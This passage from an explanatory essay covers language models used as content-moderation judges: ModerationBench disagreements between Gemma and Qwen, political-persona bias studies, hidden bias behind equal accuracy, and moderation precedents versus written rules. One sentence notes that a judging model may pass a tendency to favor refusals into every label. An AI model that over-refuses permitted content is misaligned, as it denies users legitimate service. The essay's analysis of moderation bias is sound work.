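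The ModerationBench models also applied the same rules differently. One post said that "punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma classified it as a threat because it promotes violence. Qwen classified it as a provocative political opinion, which the rules allow. Two of the researchers judged which model had made the better decision in such cases, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance (kappa = 0.27). The two models agreed on most posts, but a developer's choice between them determines how the others are decided.

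Longer policies don't necessarily solve this. On the posts Bluesky had tagged, Gemma quoted only half of the policy's 177 rules. Many of the other rules may not have been relevant, and a model's quotations don't prove what influenced it. But a developer can't assume that adding a rule will change the model's decisions.

The judging model may also have political leanings. *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), from the University of Queensland, describes an experiment in which six language models judged thousands of hateful texts and memes while playing 400 characters with relatively extreme political positions. The assigned character barely changed a model's overall accuracy, but it did change which posts the model caught. Characters were more sensitive to hatred of their own political side. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) reports an experiment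 of the same design, in which some characters were also consistently more likely to call content harmful.

Overall accuracy can hide such a bias. Suppose a test contains 100 hateful posts about the left and 100 about the right. One judge catches 80 of the posts about the left and 60 of those about the right, and another judge does the reverse. Each catches 140 of the 200, so a developer who looks only at the total would think them interchangeable. But an assistant trained on the first judge's labels would still be more likely to catch attacks on the left than on the right.

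The experiment shows that two judging models can apply the same definition of hate with similar accuracy and still protect different people. It doesn't show which way a model leans without instructions, because the researchers gave the models their political views. A single judging model may repeat such a leaning in every label it produces, along with any tendency to favor refusals.

### When the rules run out

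The ModerationBench researchers couldn't work from written definitions alone. They first tried the definitions on 100 posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote extra rules for difficult cases. They still disagreed about 31 of the 1,000 random posts. Discussion settled 21 of these and led to more changes in the guidelines. Moderators who apply a written policy presumably do the same thing less formally, so some of what looks like a hidden priority in their log may be a sensible decision about a case the rules didn't cover.

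Majumdar and colleagues compare written principles to civil law, which relies mainly on written codes, and moderation logs to common law, which also relies on earlier rulings. But common-law courts usually explain their rulings, while many log entries lack a usable reason. A later reader can't apply a precedent properly without knowing why the case was decided that way.

A little evidence suggests that precedents can add something to rules. Of the posts that Bluesky had tagged, Gemma labelled 27 "safe" when it had the full rules but flagged them when it had typical examples instead. Majumdar and colleagues judged the rules-based verdict correct in 22 of these cases and the examples-based verdict correct in five, including a political post that contained slurs. They didn't test the examples and the full rules together, so nobody knows whether a model could keep the five improvements without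 the 22 mistakes.

A developer could try this by using precedents only when the rules leave the answer open, such as when two models apply the same rule differently. Each precedent would need a reason, and approvals would have to be as easy to find as removals. The bus comment could appear with the decision "keep" and a note that the author quotes the slur to condemn it. A comment that uses the same slur as an insult could appear next to it, with the decision "remove".

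Somebody would still have to decide which of the moderators' past decisions should become precedents. This requires the same judgements as relabelling a log, but for perhaps a few hundred difficult cases instead of millions of rows.
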